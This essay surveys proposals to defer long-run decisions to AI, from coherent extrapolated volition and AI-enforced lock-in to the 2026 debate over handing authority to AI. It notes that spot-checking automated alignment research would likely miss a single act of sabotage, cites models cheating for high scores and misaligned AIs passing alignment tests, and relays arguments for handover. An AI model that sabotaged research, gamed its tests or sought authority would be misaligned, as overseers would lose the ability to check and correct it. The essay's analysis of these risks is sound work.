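Planners can test a policy only against futures that somebody has thought of, and a more capable AI might think of many that people would miss. It might also draft better treaties, or better understand which digital beings can suffer. If so, people need only build AI that can work out a good long-run arrangement and that they can trust to do so, and they can put off the hard decisions until they have it.

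People often postpone decisions until they have better tools. A port might delay its thirty-year flood plan for two years because a much better forecasting model is on the way. This is sensible if no flood comes first and the model isn't secretly biased toward the company that sells flood walls. Deferring to AGI carries the same two risks, since harm could occur during the wait and the AGI could have a hidden bias.

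### Choosing how to choose

Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version of deferral in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted a superintelligent AI to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that followed Fred's volition rather than his instructions would give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

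For a whole species, the AI would work out what each person would want and look for where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong. "Spread" is uncertainty about what somebody would want, "muddle" is contradiction among their wishes, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to them as they are now. He also thought the AI should need more agreement to act than to hold back. If nearly everyone in the port town would object to ships idling offshore if they knew what the smoke did to their lungs, the AI would stop the ships. If the townspeople would still disagree about Sunday shipping after years of reflection, it would leave that to them.

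Yudkowsky had two main reasons for not writing good values directly into the AI. Programmers who did that would preserve the moral mistakes of their own time, and everyone else would have a reason to fight over who did the programming.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity, meaning that people specify a process for finding the right standard instead of the standard itself. He points out that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and a superintelligence would probably judge better than they do. A simpler instruction would be to do whatever is morally right, but if morality required maximizing pleasure, the AI might replace humanity with something that felt more of it. Bostrom therefore considers a compromise in which the AI does what people would want on reflection, as long as morality permits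 it.

MacAskill's viatopia applies a similar idea to a whole society. All these proposals still require a good deal of planning, because somebody has to decide whose wishes count, whether that includes animals and people not yet born, and how much an improved version of a person may differ from the real one. Yudkowsky has since written that nobody should try his proposal with the first AGI they build, because it would be far too hard to get right.

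Leaving hard decisions to AI also raises a problem of consent. An AI may be certain that people would agree to a decision if they knew more, but it would still have to ask them, just as a surgeon has to ask a patient even when she is certain he would agree to the operation if he had been to medical school.

### Problems that can't wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some hard decisions can't be left to more capable AI. They think AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. On their account, deferral fails when a problem arrives before trustworthy superintelligent AI does, or when good options disappear before then. It also fails for decisions about when and how people get to use such AI. They therefore reject the view, held by many people who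 expect superintelligence, that everything depends on whether alignment fails and people lose power permanently, or succeeds and AI solves the remaining problems.

A simple inequality covers the timing. Let *A* be the year in which trustworthy AI arrives, *L* the number of years it takes to carry out its advice, and *T* the year by which a problem needs a solution. People can safely wait only if

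*A* + *L* ≤ *T*.

Suppose trustworthy AI arrives in 2032 and terrorists could release a new virus in 2033. The AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but if trials and factories take two years, the vaccine won't arrive until 2034. A government could shorten *L* by building adaptable factories now, without knowing anything about the virus.

Most of the challenges in the table have a part that needs an early decision and a part that can wait. The challenges come from MacAskill and Moorhouse, but the division into parts does not.

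| Challenge | Needs a decision early | Can probably wait |
|---|---|---|
| New biological weapons | Vaccine factories, and checks on who orders dangerous DNA | The design of particular vaccines |
| Resources beyond Earth | Whether anyone may make permanent claims | Who finally gets what |
| Rights of digital beings | Whether companies may create billions of them as property | Which kinds of mind are conscious |
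| Control of superintelligence | Who can give it orders, and who can overrule them | Very little |

Some options can close before a more capable AI is available to advise on them, such as an agreement to share resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but governments disagree about who may keep what they mine there. While nobody knows which country will lead, each has some reason to agree to share, in case it falls behind. Once one country has a fleet of mining robots, it has much less reason to share and could reject even a fair division proposed by a superintelligence. A temporary ban on permanent claims might be enough to keep the question open.

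Deferring to a superintelligence works least well for deciding who should control it, because someone will already control it by the time anyone can ask. That person could use its advice to keep control. For example, if the owner of a port had an AI that did exactly what he wanted, it could help him stop the city from overruling him.

Governments can also affect how soon they get help from AI themselves. A legislature that took three years to approve an AI supplier would be regulating companies whose AI advisers were far better than its own. It could speed up approval well before superintelligence arrived, probably without needing a theory of the good society.

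### Leaving alignment to AI

People can't leave all of alignment to aligned AI, because they would first have to align that AI, but some developers hope to leave most of it. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an OpenAI team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever said in 2023 that it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, doesn't think people are ready to align AI smarter than themselves. But he thinks they need only do the "much easier" task of building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

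This deferral is modest, since people would hand over research and not political power, but they would still have to decide whether to believe the results. One participant in a discussion on *rohinmshah's shortform* compares training an AI to hiring a worker who comes as 10,000 copies, each thinking 50 times faster than everyone else. Together the copies would do the work of 500,000 people, so if a person needs an hour to check ten hours of it, checking everything would take 50,000 people. Transformer puts the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risks at about 600 in 2025, enough to check about 1% of the work. Checking a random 1% would be enough to show that the copies were generally careless, but it would very likely miss a single act of sabotage.

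Other AI systems could do the rest of the checking, though they might share the same blind spots. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, doubts that people can count on any of the available fixes for models that cheat to get high scores. He also expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two. If he is right on both points, the problems may arrive before trustworthy AI does. He would therefore slow down now, until people have the security and governance they will need to stop later.

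In the same online discussion, rohinmshah objects to the claim that Google DeepMind's plan is to have AI do its alignment work. He argues that critics may think the company's other methods can't work on powerful AI, but the company doesn't share that belief. He thinks several of those methods could go quite far, including ones that help people supervise AI or examine what happens inside it.

### Arrangements that could last for millions of years

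A mistake about who controls AI would matter much more if nobody could undo it. Lock-in means that an arrangement has become extremely hard to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Human institutions change partly because their founders die, later officials understand the rules differently, and some stop caring about the rules. AI could remove each of these causes. An institution could store a precise description of its goals in several places and repair any damaged copy by comparing it with the others. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, and the institution loses its goals only if most copies are damaged in the same year, then its yearly chance of losing them is far below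 1%.

| Number of copies | Average time until the goals are lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years |
| 3 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 100,000 years |
| 11 | 2.3 billion years |

These numbers are illustrative, and real copies wouldn't be fully independent, since a single software bug or corrupt administrator could damage all of them.

People can come to interpret a text differently even when its wording is perfectly preserved. The institution could therefore also keep a copy of an AI system that understood what the founders wanted, and restart it for each new case. This would be like American judges being able to wake James Madison, explain the internet to him, and ask what he thought about a wiretap. Starting from the same copy each time would prevent a thousand cases from gradually changing the system's views. But whoever explained new developments to the system would have some influence over its answers.

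Finally, AI officials and police could enforce the goals even if no one else believed in them. The institution would also have to survive outside attacks. Finnveden and colleagues think it could if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They describe what is possible rather than what is likely, and they assume that the institution's builders can align AI with the goals they choose.

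To see why this raises the stakes, suppose an arrangement is worse than some alternative by an amount *v* each year, and has a chance *h* of being replaced each year. The expected total loss is

*v*/*h*.

Half of national constitutions last no more than 19 years, which corresponds to an *h* of about 3.6% and an average life of about 27 years. If AI lowered *h* to one in a million, the average life would be a million years, and the same flaw would do about 36,000 times as much harm. The formula applies whether a committee chose the arrangement or it grew out of a price war between two AI suppliers. Someone who worries about lock-in therefore has reason to fear both a confident plan and leaving things alone.

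Lock-in could protect good things, such as a ban on slavery, but a European government that locked in its principles in 1700 would probably have protected slavery. The risk of locking in bad principles is a good reason to defer decisions about ultimate goals, and just as good a reason to decide now who will be able to lock anything in.

### The silent consensus

Ball, who had argued for a government that mostly reacts to AI, sounded more worried in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. *The Silent Consensus*, the version he published on OpenAI's website, warns that people could make wise decisions at every step and still end up with an outcome they don't want. He thinks Silicon Valley has many positive visions of technology, such as fusion power and flying cars, but no positive vision of its institutions.

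Like Kulveit and colleagues in their account of gradual disempowerment, Ball fears that competition will drive people to give up control of commerce, and that markets may come to serve machines at least as much as people. He adds that many people who build AI already expect human primacy to end, though they usually say so only in private.

Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes Elon Musk's prediction that AI will be in charge in the long term, because it is hard to imagine people in charge of something far more intelligent than all of them combined. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, finds it easy to oppose a handover in principle, but thinks that betting on machines has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades. He concludes that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves over to AI, whatever they intend.

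Whether this resignation does harm depends on the payoffs, as it did for the two developers with a testing agreement. If companies would keep human managers as long as their rivals did, believing that a handover is inevitable could help cause it. If a company without human managers wins whatever the others do, people who want to keep control need an enforceable rule.

The Harvard Salient, a student publication, reports that Ball wants companies to stop creating the kinds of AI most likely to end human primacy. He would also restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. He prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation, because a ban might drive development underground. The Salient objects that his plan could create a government-backed monopoly, probably including OpenAI, run by some of the people whose view Ball criticises. It also finds his "human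 chauvinism" empty, since he defends human rule because it is human and says little about what people should do with it.

The complaint about monopoly is a good one if the Salient, whose account is hostile, describes the proposal fairly. It would also be an odd proposal from Ball, who began his team's blog in August with Madison's doubts about trusting "parchment barriers" to restrain power. A monopoly's written promise to keep humans in charge would be such a barrier.

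### The handover dispute

The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo moved to San Francisco in autumn 2026 and was surprised by what people there considered a good outcome. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), she describes an employee of a large AI company who expected people to live under the permanent rule of a benevolent AI. He told her this wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option after superintelligence, and it was much better than everyone dying.

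Teslo distinguishes this view from that of a smaller group who would accept human extinction if something better replaced us. In the handover she objects to, people survive in comfort but no longer decide where their civilisation is going. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also finds hardly any answer to how people would remain useful to each other. She had been in the city for three weeks, so her essay is poor evidence of how common the view is, but her questions don't depend on how many people hold it.

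Scott Alexander has defended handover openly. He describes several versions and, in Teslo's reading, favours one in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If the AI really were wiser and kinder than any government, overruling it would only make people's lives worse. The newsletter Obsolete opposes handover but explains its appeal. Once robot surgeons are much safer than human ones, it may be wrong to let a person operate. If AI became that much better at everything else, leaving people in charge might feel like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship.

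A lot depends on how people would check that an AI is aligned. Suppose half of all candidate AIs are aligned, and that a battery of tests passes 95% of the aligned ones and 20% of the others. About 17% of the AIs that pass would then be misaligned. That risk might be acceptable in a port, which can go back to its old system, but it is terrible for a single decision that puts everything at stake and that nobody can reverse. More tests would help only if a misaligned AI that fooled one couldn't fool the next in the same way.

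The dispute reached company heads on 25 November, when Axios reported that some people at Anthropic favoured handing over certain decisions to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* describes this as a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. The Axios report relied on unnamed sources, and Mowshowitz thinks its "top AI executives" largely represented a position that OpenAI often promotes. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang had spoken publicly against giving up human control.

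Critics also cite an Anthropic slide from several years ago on which, according to Obsolete, co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote, "What is our vision for a better world ...". The words in brackets may have been a joke, and a slide that old is weak evidence of the company's current plans. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

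In his reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces at length, Amodei calls turning government over to AI "a terrible idea". Defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it decides better and faster than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that people shouldn't give up self-determination even if it is true, and that the same argument applies "word for word" to rule by AI. He and Alexander therefore disagree about what democracy is for. A truly trustworthy AI would weaken the case for democracy if people need it mainly because human rulers are selfish and make mistakes, but not if people have a right to govern themselves, even badly. Alexander could reply that people might vote for a handover, but if it were permanent, later generations couldn't vote to end it.

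Amodei also distinguishes governing people from doing tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He thinks AI should do many tasks, but not all, from start to finish. Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision, and Amodei would consider slowing some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. In CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he accuses rival companies of "vibes-based" positioning because they praise human agency while selling more and more automation.

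Amodei's distinction is useful, but an AI that does enough tasks can end up governing. Suppose AI drafts a country's laws, forecasts their effects, and summarises the public's objections for a minister who has ten minutes to decide. She still signs everything, so in Amodei's terms the AI has only done tasks.

*Obsolete* counters that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AGI at all, and that nobody has asked the public. It also points out that Amodei, who suggested joint oversight by several democratic governments in a September interview, said this would be "the work of years" but thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. By the inequality given earlier, that oversight would come too late unless governments started very soon or developers slowed down, and Amodei has called for a slowdown.

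Other researchers reject handover too. According to Mowshowitz, Leike disavows the consensus that Ball describes, which is compatible with wanting AI to do alignment research. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. He thinks people will lose control on the current path. His alternative would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Plan A contains such a limit but needs the United States and China to agree.

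Mowshowitz concludes that the companies' plan is "no plan". He argues that most of their leaders know people don't want a handover, and that they talk about democracy in the hope that somebody, perhaps the AI itself, will think of something. He thinks every alternative he has seen, apart from not building superintelligence, is either worse than handover or too unstable to last. He is right that no company has published a detailed account of how people would stay in charge of something much more capable than they are. Somebody might still be able to write one, and he says he would welcome it. The AI Futures Project expects an indefinite halt to be unstable, so not building superintelligence might not last either.

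The political scientist Henry Farrell rejects the terms of the debate. In *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, published in Programmable Mutter, he complains that the hopeful and terrible scenarios both assume godlike AI and differ mainly in whether the god is on our side. He prefers to treat AI as a social and cultural technology, and wants more varied ways to think about it. If he is right, people may never face a single moment of handover, but they would still have to decide which powers to give to which systems, and whether a court, a ministry or a port could take those powers back.

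Humans need to know what they have already handed over to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to require AI companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated. Legislators could similarly ask ministries how many AI-drafted decisions officials sign unchanged.
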